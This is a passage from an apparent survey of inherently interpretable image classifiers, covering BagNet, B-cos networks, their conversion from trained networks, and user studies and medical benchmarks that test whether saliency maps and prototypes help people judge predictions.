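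The small patches make some faults easy to see. Brendel and Bethge searched the validation images for the patches that scored highest for each class. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background, because people often hold the fish up for the camera. Patches of text scored highly for the book jacket class, which led the network to confuse book jackets with printed T-shirts and websites.

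They also used BagNet's maps to predict what matters to other networks. They covered the 100 8-by-8-pixel squares that each map ranked most important, about an eighth of the picture, and recorded the average probability that ResNet-50 still gave its leading class. It was 0.263 with the 17-pixel BagNet's maps and 0.492 with Integrated Gradients computed on ResNet-50 itself. Since a map of one network's computation can't be a faithful account of another's, this result mainly shows that the test rewards any map that finds informative places.

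Recent medical classifiers use similar designs. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) averages patch scores for chest x-rays and shows each score as evidence for or against a disease, with pale patches marking scores near zero. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds a transformer to a BagNet backbone for retina photographs, so that the classifier can use relations between distant regions. But attention mixes information between cells, so the map loses BagNet's guarantee that each cell's score depends only on its own patch.

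### The B-cos unit

B-cos networks can use the whole picture. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace the weighted sum inside a network's units with

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{\top}x\;\cdot\;|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to a length of 1 and $\cos(x,\hat w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With $B=1$ the second factor disappears and the unit is linear. With a higher $B$, the output shrinks when the input and the weights point in different directions.

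Take a unit with the weights (1, 0) and $B=2$:

| Input | Linear unit | Cosine | B-cos unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A B-cos unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the input points in the same direction as the weights. The inputs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so the output for either is at most 5.

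### One linear map per picture

For the input (3, 4), the unit multiplies its weights by 0.6, so it acts as a linear unit with the weights (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. Every B-cos layer can be rewritten this way as a table of weights that depends on the layer's input. A chain of linear steps collapses into one, so the whole network becomes

$$f(x)=W_L(a_L)\cdots W_2(a_2)\,W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x$$

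where $a_j$ is the input to layer $j$. The row of $W(x)$ for a class contains one weight per input value. Multiplying each weight by its input value gives contributions that add up to the logit.

Suppose a second unit in the same layer has the weights (0, 1). Its output for (3, 4) is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Both outputs, 1.8 and 3.2, go to a unit in the next layer with the weights (0.6, 0.8). The cosine there is about 0.991, and the output is about 3.61. Multiplying the layers together gives weights of about (0.357, 0.635) on the original inputs, so the first input contributed 1.07 to the output and the second contributed 2.54.

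Attention layers fit into the product unchanged, because attention is already a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. Böhle and colleagues treat normalisation similarly, as multiplication by a factor that depends on the input.

The contributions add up exactly to the output, but other sets of numbers would too. In the table above, the second input contributes zero for (3, 4), yet covering it (setting it to 0) would raise the output from 1.8 to 3. The map wouldn't lead a user to expect this, because the formula treats the cosine as fixed and doesn't credit any input with changing it. This may partly explain why the B-cos ResNet-50 reached only a weak correlation in Hesse and colleagues' single-patch test.

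### Removing the bias terms

Srinivas and Fleuret describe a ReLU network with a linear rule of almost the same form, $f(x)=W(x)x+b(x)$, where the extra term $b(x)$ comes from the network's biases. A map based on $W(x)$ omits this term.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Böhle and colleagues kept the constants in several B-cos networks and measured the gap between the two highest logits. With some kinds of normalisation, including the kind used in ResNet-50, the constants made up most of the gap, so the map would have left out most of what decided the label.

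They therefore remove the constants from every layer. In normalisation layers, this includes the learned shift and the stored average that the layer normally subtracts. They keep one fixed constant at the output, which is the same for every class and so doesn't affect their ranking. In vision transformers they also keep the position vectors, which encode where each patch came from. Part of a transformer's score comes from these vectors rather than from the pixels, so its map is not quite complete.

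A B-cos ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet reaches 75.9% accuracy, 0.2 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. Other architectures lose more. ConvNeXt-Tiny, trained on a longer schedule, loses 5.0 points, and the smallest vision transformer loses 10.3.

### Why people can read the map

Removing the constants makes the map complete but not legible. The exact weights of a ReLU network typically look like noise. B-cos weights look more like the object because of training, which raises the logit of the correct class. A unit produces its largest output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input, so the weights tend to turn towards patterns that are common in the class. A higher $B$ penalises poor matches more and strengthens this tendency.

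As $B$ rose in a small CIFAR-10 network, the maps located objects better but accuracy fell, from 93.8% at $B=1.25$ to 93.2% at $B=2$ and 92.4% at $B=2.5$. The effect of $B$ on individual units is less regular. *B-cos LM* (2025), which applies the method to language models, found that at $B=2.5$ the best matches between inputs and weights were closer than at lower values, but some pairs matched very poorly.

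A complete map can still be confusing. Some of Böhle and colleagues' networks highlighted the top edge of every picture because they had learned to use it as a substitute for the missing constants. The edge raised the logits of all classes, and features of the object then lowered the logits of the wrong ones. The maps correctly showed the edge's influence, but a user would have learned little about the object from them. Böhle and colleagues changed the training target so that the network no longer had to give wrong classes strongly negative logits, and the new network's maps focused on the object.

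### The coloured display

B-cos networks receive six values per pixel: red, green, blue, and one minus each. With only the usual three, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0) and can't contribute to a sum of products. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same problem, so it gives a crow's black plumage little or no attribution. With six values, every pixel's values add up to 3, so dark and bright pixels have an equal chance to contribute.

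The extra values also let the software draw the weights in colour. The six-value code gives each colour its own direction, whereas in the three-value code a nearly black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as a bright red one (1, 0, 0). Since training turns the weights towards the input, the software can convert the direction of a pixel's six weights back into a colour. It displays only pixels with a positive total contribution and makes those with larger weights more opaque.

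The coloured display looks like a cut-out of the object on a plain background. It can show the outline of a bird's beak and the ring around its eye, where a heatmap would show a bright area on the head. This makes the explanation less spatially coarse and gives some idea of the pattern that the weights matched.

A yellow breast appears yellow in the display because the weights for this picture point towards yellow. The network computes a new $W(x)$ for every picture, so the display doesn't show how far the score would fall if the breast were grey. The display also omits all evidence against the class, although the underlying contributions include it.

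### The grid-pointing test

Böhle and colleagues test their maps with the grid pointing game. They join nine pictures of different classes into a 3 by 3 grid and compute a map for each of the nine classes. The score for a class is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls on the right picture:

$$L_c=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{picture of }c}A_c^{+}(p)}{\sum_{p}A_c^{+}(p)}$$

Here $A_c^{+}(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero. If the positive attributions add up to 8 on the goldfish and 2 elsewhere, the score is 80%. A uniform map scores about 11%. The researchers build 500 grids from pictures that the network classifies correctly and confidently. For vision transformers they use 2 by 2 grids, where a uniform map scores 25%.

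The B-cos ResNet-50 scores 90.2%. Integrated Gradients scores 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57.5% on the B-cos version, so B-cos training also makes a network easier to explain with a post-hoc method. Grad-CAM does well on this test too, but its maps are much coarser.

The test measures whether a map points at the right object, which is only indirectly related to faithfulness. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that if a neighbouring picture raises the goldfish logit, a faithful map will mark that picture and lose points. The test also can't distinguish a network that relied on the fish from one that relied on the water around it, since both are in the same picture.

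### Converting a trained network

Training a B-cos network from scratch wastes the work that went into a user's existing network. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) instead converts the trained network into a B-cos network.

They start by giving it six colour channels. The standard software subtracts the average colour and rescales each channel, which turns red into some value $r'$ and one minus red into $-r'$. Each weight $w$ in the first layer becomes $w/2$ for the original channel and $-w/2$ for the new one:

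$$\frac{w}{2}\,r'+\Big(-\frac{w}{2}\Big)(-r')=w\,r'$$

The first layer's output is the same as before, so the predictions don't change. The network is now formally a B-cos network with $B=1$, apart from its constants and the lengths of its weight vectors. Arya and colleagues keep those lengths and the ReLUs because the rest of the network has adapted to both. But subtracting the average colour brings back one weakness, because a pixel of exactly that colour becomes six zeros and can't contribute.

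Next they remove the constants and set $B$ to 2. These steps do change the predictions, so they fine-tune the network on ImageNet for up to 90 epochs. They make both changes at once because this is simpler and introducing them gradually worked about as well.

Both changes are necessary. A converted ResNet-18 scored 87.4% on the grid-pointing test, but only 33.8% with $B=1$ and 46.8% with its constants left in. In another trial, letting the normalisation layers keep subtracting their stored averages hardly changed accuracy, from 71.5% to 71.0%, but reduced the localisation score from 86.8% to 28.8%.

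These are the ImageNet accuracies in percent. The third column shows the ordinary network after the same amount of extra training, without the conversion.

| Network | Original | Original, trained further | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights (v1) | 76.1 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights (v2) | 80.9 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
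| ViT-Ti | 70.3 | 72.1 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

Arya and colleagues report that converted networks often outperform the originals. Five of their twelve do, but the extra training explains much of this. Only two of the twelve, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, beat an ordinary network given the same extra training.

Converting a ResNet-50 raises accuracy by 0.4 points with the older weights but lowers it by 3.6 points with the newer ones. Most of that loss seems to come from the fine-tuning recipe, since the ordinary network loses 3.2 points under the same recipe. The newer weights came from longer training with more varied copies of the pictures, and the plainer fine-tuning recipe apparently undoes part of the benefit. Böhle and colleagues reached 79.5% by training a B-cos ResNet-50 from scratch for 600 epochs, so a better recipe might recover much of the loss, but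 with far more computation.

Conversion was on average 5.2 times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy. This average covers only the ten converted networks that matched the accuracy of training from scratch, which the two largest transformers with convolutional first layers never did. It also leaves out the time spent on the original training, which is reasonable for someone who downloads the weights.

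Localisation improved by 32.7 to 71.0 percentage points. For ResNet-50 it rose from 24.8% to 92.4% with the older weights and from 24.2% to 91.7% with the newer ones. The starting figures come from the ordinary network's $W(x)x$, which for a ReLU network is Input×Gradient, a weak method on this test. Arya and colleagues found that two converted networks also did clearly better than post-hoc maps of the originals, including Grad-CAM.

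As with InfoDisent, the maps explain only the converted network.

### Converting CLIP

Arya and colleagues also converted a CLIP image encoder with a ResNet-50 backbone. They trained the converted encoder to reproduce the original's image embeddings, so it still works with the original text encoder and can produce a map for any written description.

The converted network keeps most of CLIP's accuracy on some tasks and loses a good deal on others. These are accuracies in percent without training on the task, for versions fine-tuned on ImageNet or on CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web:

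| Task | Original CLIP | Converted, ImageNet | Converted, CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60 | 59 | 52 |
| Pets | 86 | 83 | 80 |
| Cars | 54 | 37 | 35 |
| Handwritten digits | 58 | 38 | 38 |

A user who wants to recognise cars would therefore pay a high price for the maps.

The sharpest CLIP maps also explain a score that CLIP doesn't use to classify the picture. CLIP's last layer combines vectors from all the cells into one picture vector. Maps for the similarity between that vector and the text were spread widely over the picture. Arya and colleagues got much more focused maps by giving extra weight to the cells that best matched the text. The contributions on these maps add up to the similarity between the reweighted vector and the text.

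### Alignment without conversion

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue that ordinary pretrained networks already contain legible patterns, and that a better backward pass can reveal them. In a ReLU network, a unit with a negative input passes no signal back, so a tiny change in the picture can remove part of a pattern from the saliency map. Their method lets such units pass back a reduced signal without changing the network's predictions.

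They replaced gradients with these softened signals in four existing procedures and tested three ImageNet networks on 1,000 pictures, which improved the results in 46 of 60 comparisons. But the weights on the map are no longer the ones the network applied, so the method no longer provides the exact sum that B-cos does. One variant, which repeatedly changes the picture in the direction of the map, added ostrich-like necks and beaks to photographs without ostriches. These changes show what the network associates with "ostrich", but they don't explain why it labelled the original photograph as it did.

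### An exact map can still be coarse

BagNet's map gives one number per class for each patch, and a B-cos contribution map gives one for each pixel. Even if the model's design makes every number exact, the map is still a coarse explanation, because each number combines features such as stripes and the color yellow, as a CAM value does.

Researchers can split a B-cos score further, because they can compute the same product of layers up to any unit inside the network. Böhle and colleagues drew maps for single directions in a DenseNet's feature space and found directions that responded to bicycle wheels, red beaks and faces with headgear. They named these directions by looking at examples, as users of CRAFT and ACE do.

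Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, make this split part of the classifier. They object that B-cos maps highlight important pixels without explaining which concepts the model uses. Their network passes its features through a sparse autoencoder without constants, and the later layers receive only the reconstruction. The reconstruction error, which a post-hoc autoencoder leaves unexplained, therefore can't affect the label. The logit is then an exact sum over concepts:

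$$s_c=\sum_k\text{contribution}_{c,k}$$

Each concept's activation is in turn an exact sum over pixels, so every concept has its own map. In one image of a school bus, a concept that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the logit.

That percentage describes only one picture. The weight on "yellow" depends on the other concepts present, so painting the bus white would not necessarily lower the logit by 4.3%. To measure the actual effect, the user has to run the network on a picture of a white bus.

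## Testing explanations on people

An exact breakdown of a class score is useful only if people can do something with it. Researchers test this by giving people tasks that a good explanation should make easier.

| Task | What a high score suggests | What can distort the score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the network's output for a new image | People have learned a rule the network follows | Assuming that the network is always right |
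| Judge whether a prediction is right | People can catch errors | Recognising the object without the explanation |
| Tell which class the network chose | Explanations for different classes look different | A display that gives the answer away |
| Find a bias | People notice a cue the network shouldn't use | A cue so obvious that almost any map exposes it |

An explanation can help people with one task but not another. For example, if the class the network chose always had the brightest saliency map, people could identify the network's choice every time without knowing whether it was correct.

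### Why ratings are weak evidence

Some studies ask people for their opinion of an explanation instead. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rate, from 1 to 5, whether each gradient map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. But trust is desirable only when the classification is correct, and a map can look informative without being faithful.

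Ratings also tend to rise and fall together. In *LLEXICORP* (2025), which adds written descriptions to concept maps, participants agreed in 61% of responses that the map highlighted the right areas. When they accepted both the visual pattern and the highlighted areas, they also rated the explanation useful 89% of the time. These ratings don't show that anyone could have used the explanation to predict or correct the network.

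People's ratings of their own understanding have a similar weakness. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), by a different team from TCAV's, tested four methods on 950 people. On a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good", participants rated their understanding at 3.7 on average after reading about the method and 3.8 after the task. The average fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores on the task. They still valued explanations highly. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

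### Predicting the output for a new image

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training pictures and the network's results on them. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the training pictures, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph. Half of those who saw maps and half of those who didn't were also shown the network's class scores.

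Participants who saw saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference is less than one photograph in 14 and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The class scores had no significant effect.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without maps. Participants with maps mentioned the background and colour less often. The maps could therefore mislead people if the network relies on lighting or contrast, which a map can't attribute to particular pixels. Someone who correctly notices the legs still doesn't know how far the score would fall without them.

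Participants found the network's errors especially hard to predict. Across all groups, they correctly predicted the network's answer for 79.4% of correct detections, 46.9% of false detections and 36.7% of missed animals. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. Always predicting that the network would detect the animal would have been correct for ten photographs, or 71%, better than the average for participants who saw maps.

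### Results that depend on the dataset

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three classification problems, with roughly 30 in each group. Participants studied three batches of five pictures with the network's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. After each batch, they predicted the network's label for seven new pictures without maps. Hiding the maps matters because participants could otherwise score perfectly without learning anything if the maps simply encoded the label.

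These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the three batches:

| Shown with the training pictures | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Red or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map that ignores the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves, where the network relied on the background. A coarse map is enough to show that the network is using the snow instead of the animal. With leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. None of the six saliency methods helped with foxes.

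Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because they show which regions the network uses but not which features it detects there. The highlighted regions of the two foxes looked very similar, so knowing the location didn't help participants much. This explanation fits the argument that saliency maps are coarse explanations, but it rests on a comparison of only three datasets. It also can't be the full explanation, because CRAFT shows concepts as well as locations and didn't help with the foxes either.

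The CRAFT paper reports the same averages for the other methods as this table. Fel and colleagues therefore seem to have compared new CRAFT participants with groups from the earlier experiment, which makes CRAFT's lead on huskies and wolves somewhat less conclusive.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to accept or reject labels from a ResNet-34. About half worked on ImageNet pictures and half on Stanford Dogs. All five groups saw the network's confidence. One group saw nothing else, two saw saliency maps, and one saw a map from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training pictures of the predicted class, a simple example-based explanation.

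On unaltered pictures, half of which the network had mislabelled, participants accepted these percentages of predictions:

| Shown besides the confidence | ImageNet, right | ImageNet, wrong | Dogs, right | Dogs, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 39.2 | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 40.6 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 83.8 | 39.6 | 71.2 | 53.8 |
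| Three similar pictures | 89.3 | 36.7 | 79.6 | 67.0 |

Extremal Perturbation is a saliency method that searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. On ImageNet, its maps and those of Grad-CAM hardly changed how many wrong labels people accepted. Showing people similar pictures helped slightly, perhaps because they could see that the predicted bird had different colours. On the dog images, similar pictures raised acceptance of wrong labels by almost 9 points and of right labels by only about 4. Breeds can look so alike that pictures of the wrong breed seem to confirm the label.

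Whether accepting more of the network's labels does harm depends on how often the network is right. Showing people similar pictures looked harmful when half of the labels were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to reflect the usual mix of easy and hard pictures, in which most labels are right. After this reweighting, people shown similar pictures of dogs judged 82.9% of predictions correctly, compared with 81.1% for accepting every label above a fixed confidence. The groups shown heatmaps or only the confidence did worse than both.

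### Heatmaps and prototypes on the same tasks

HIVE used two main tasks to compare heatmaps with prototypes. In one, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four classes and picked the class they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each method had 50 participants per task. These are the percentages for the CUB birds:

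| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right predictions | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Accepted wrong predictions | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Picked the correct class, network right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Picked the correct class, network wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | – | – |

Guessing would give 25% in the last two rows. ProtoPNet did better than Grad-CAM at helping people reject wrong predictions, but worse at helping them pick the correct class from four. These results don't support ranking prototypes above heatmaps in general.

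BagNet shows that an exact explanation can still be hard to use. It always predicts the class with the highest total patch score, so participants only had to find the strongest of four heatmaps to identify its prediction. They managed this for 50.4% of the pictures it classified correctly and 30.0% of those it got wrong. People apparently couldn't compare the totals by eye.

Kim and colleagues tested ProtoTree, a prototype network, by asking people to rate how similar its matched patches looked. The ratings were almost unrelated to the network's own similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06.

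The comparison required simplifying the explanations. Participants saw ProtoPNet's matching patches without the similarity scores or weights, and they worked through only the last two decisions of ProtoTree. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding these values and separating the prototypes by class doesn't follow the network's actual procedure. Colin and colleagues object that a test should measure complexity too. In HIVE's pilot studies, however, the full tree overwhelmed participants, which is itself a problem with using it as an explanation.

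### Narrower tests in recent studies

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people heatmaps of photographs containing at least two objects and asked which class the model was focusing on. This tests whether a map points to the intended object, but not whether it shows which parts of that object the network used. For example, a map that outlines a whole dog would do well even if the network used only its ears.

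In the ConEx study's matching task, Elisha and colleagues gave people five candidate concepts from the same class and let them select up to three. If an answer counted as right whenever it included the correct candidate, someone who picked three at random would score 60%, which would make ConEx's 72% much less impressive.

### EPIC's two user studies

EPIC adds prototypes to a trained network without changing its predictions, so its user studies bear on the claim that prototypes explain more than heatmaps. Borycki and colleagues ran two studies on ImageNet and CUB, each with 60 participants per dataset recruited through Clickworker. Each participant answered 20 questions. The researchers excluded anyone who gave the same answer to every question and kept recruiting until they had 60 valid responses.

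In the first study, people saw a picture and EPIC's explanation, then said whether they were fairly or somewhat confident that the prediction was right or wrong. These are the percentages of correct judgements:

| Method | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong | CUB, network right | CUB, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 63.7 | 44.7 | 61.1 | 29.4 |
| InfoDisent | 60.2 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 42.7 |
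| ProtoPNet | – | – | 73.2 | 46.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.8 | 44.8 | 72.4 | 32.8 |

EPIC doesn't beat Grad-CAM in any column. The bird results are the most worrying. People scored 29.4% on wrong predictions, meaning they accepted 70.6% of them, compared with 61.1% of the right ones. If half of the predictions were wrong, people would have judged about 45% correctly, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

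Only the EPIC row comes from the new study. The Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet rows come from HIVE, which recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk several years earlier and used different networks and displays. The seven-point gap between EPIC and Grad-CAM on correct ImageNet predictions is therefore poor evidence that EPIC is worse, and their nearly identical scores on incorrect predictions don't show that they are equally good. The InfoDisent row comes from an earlier paper by Struski and colleagues. It is the closest comparison because it used the same design and platform as EPIC's study, but InfoDisent explains a modified classifier that makes different mistakes. EPIC's study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether EPIC made people more or less accurate.

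In the second study, participants saw explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and had to identify which one it had predicted. Those given EPIC's explanations were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet and 55.0% on CUB, where guessing gives 50%. One possible reason for the low accuracy is that EPIC's classes share channels, so the two explanations may contain some of the same prototypes.

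For CUB, Borycki and colleagues also list InfoDisent at 64.7%, ProtoPNet at 51.5%, PIP-Net at 60.0%, ProtoConcepts at 62.1% and LucidPPN at 67.9%. InfoDisent scored 59.3% on ImageNet. These figures come from three earlier papers, so some of the differences may be due to the participants and pictures. This test has no Grad-CAM result, so it provides no evidence that prototypes are more useful than saliency maps.

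Borycki and colleagues report that both EPIC scores are significantly above chance (p = 0.0008 and 0.009). The spread they list for ImageNet, 0.495, matches the spread of individual right-or-wrong answers, since √(0.568 × 0.432) ≈ 0.495. If they also calculated the p-values from individual answers, they treated each person's answers as independent, which would overstate the certainty if some participants were consistently better than others.

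### Why people accept wrong predictions

Most explanations show evidence for the predicted class, and a network has such evidence even when it is wrong. If it mistakes a husky for a wolf because of snow and pointed ears, a faithful explanation will highlight both. Grad-CAM removes negative totals and EPIC lists only positive contributions, so the reader doesn't see the evidence against the label, and the explanation of a wrong prediction can look normal.

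Nguyen and colleagues note that heatmaps tend to cover the main object whether or not the label is right. Someone who sees a bright patch on a bird may take it as support for the species name, although it would support any other species equally well. People who can't identify the bird themselves have little other evidence for judging the label.

People may also trust a prediction more just because it comes with an explanation. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which highlighting words in reviews increased trust in a classifier, even when the words were chosen at random. Making an explanation more detailed or attractive could strengthen this effect without helping people detect errors.

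Explanations don't always make people more likely to accept wrong predictions, though. HIVE had no group without explanations, so its high acceptance rates can't be attributed to them. The study by Nguyen and colleagues did have such a group. On dog images, explanations raised acceptance of wrong labels in three of four groups and lowered it in the fourth, which saw a map that ignored the classifier. On ImageNet, explanations hardly changed acceptance. Explanations can also reduce trust when they expose an obvious fault, such as reliance on snow.

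### A fair test of less coarse explanations

EPIC is unusually well suited to testing whether extra detail helps, because it and Grad-CAM can explain the same predictions by the same network. Researchers could randomly assign participants to see no explanation, Grad-CAM, EPIC's boxes on the test picture alone, or those boxes with the matching training patches. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the patches help. Adding a group that sees a map unrelated to the network would show the effect of merely having an explanation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a similar principle in their FaCT study, in which 38 people judged example pictures of concepts with or without maps, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept.

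The questions also need to depend on information that a heatmap leaves out. A heatmap may be enough to show that the network relies on a watermark. To test whether an explanation conveys more detail, researchers could ask whether the label would change if a dog kept its shape but had fur of another colour, then run the network on the edited picture to get the right answer. Participants should answer some questions about new pictures without seeing explanations, so that the display doesn't give the answer away.

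Each group needs an explanation that fits the question, as Elisha and colleagues argue for saliency maps. If one group saw a plain husky heatmap and another saw prototypes chosen to separate huskies from Shih-tzus, the heatmap would be at a disadvantage unrelated to its coarseness.

Researchers should report results separately for right and wrong predictions, because a single accuracy figure depends on the proportion of each. They should also record how long participants take. In HIVE, the average session lasted 13.6 minutes for ProtoPNet and 6.9 for Grad-CAM. Participants should resemble the intended users. Nguyen and colleagues found that machine learning experts scored 76.7% with similar pictures and 68.0% with Grad-CAM, but they tested only 11 people.

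The sample has to be large enough to detect the expected difference. For two groups compared at the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ requires roughly

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

participants per group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of participants' scores. With a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, as in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 77 people per group. With 25 points, a typical value in HIVE, it takes about 400.

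## Keeping the network or replacing it

In user studies, neither heatmaps nor prototypes reliably helped people catch a classifier's mistakes. Rudin's case for replacing black boxes doesn't depend on such studies. It rests on an argument about what explanations can be:

1. An explanation that is simpler than the network must misdescribe it somewhere.
2. In high-stakes decisions, such errors do serious harm.
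3. An interpretable model with about the same accuracy usually exists.
4. People should therefore use the interpretable model for those decisions.

Rudin proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. She concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, that many organisations lack the staff, and that companies can earn more from a secret model than from an open one.

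### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin considers explanations that are themselves models, built to imitate the network. She reasons that if such an explanation matched the network completely, it would equal the network, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and she concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the network.

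An imitation can agree perfectly with the original model and still not be faithful to how it works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found an effect of race in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may use only other factors that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

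This objection applies to LIME's linear models but not to every explanation of an image classifier. CAM describes the arithmetic of a ResNet's head exactly but leaves out the backbone. "Covering this corner lowered the logit by 2" is true of the network, though it omits nearly everything the network did. Such explanations are coarse, but they are wrong only if a reader takes them to cover more than they do. An incomplete explanation can therefore be enough to answer a limited question, as it was for the source tag on the horse photographs.

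Rudin also objects that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense, and this objection does fit these cases. The harm depends on how people use the explanation, and hospitals often use heatmaps to answer more than a limited question.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

The CheXlocalize benchmark compared saliency maps with radiologists on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined them independently to set a human standard. The researchers computed maps with seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, and turned each map into an outline by applying a brightness threshold. They scored an outline $A$ against the reference outline $B$ by the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together:

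$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

An outline that covers the whole lesion and an equally large area around it scores 0.5.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best. Its overlap was still 24.0% lower than the radiologists' on average, and its brightest point fell inside the finding 29.4% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The gap was widest for small or irregular findings. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% lower. But Grad-CAM's outlines were better than the radiologists' for consolidation and atelectasis.

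A map that misses the lesion may still be faithful to the network, for instance if the network detects a collapsed lung by the tube doctors insert to treat it. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that it can't distinguish errors in the maps from the network's reliance on unexpected cues.

Saliency maps do better when compared with eye-tracking data. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On one metric, Grad-CAM's maps scored about as well as a baseline that compares radiologists with one another. This is evidence that the maps are plausible to a human reader, but not that they are faithful to how the network reaches its prediction.

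For a hospital, it matters more whether a heatmap can warn that a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both networks on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each Grad-CAM map they computed the enrichment:

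$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the picture that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers half of the picture and contains 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. A uniform map scores 1.

The table shows how often a correct positive finding by the DenseNet scored higher than a false one; chance would give 0.5. Confidence here means the distance between the network's output and its threshold for reporting the finding.

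| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

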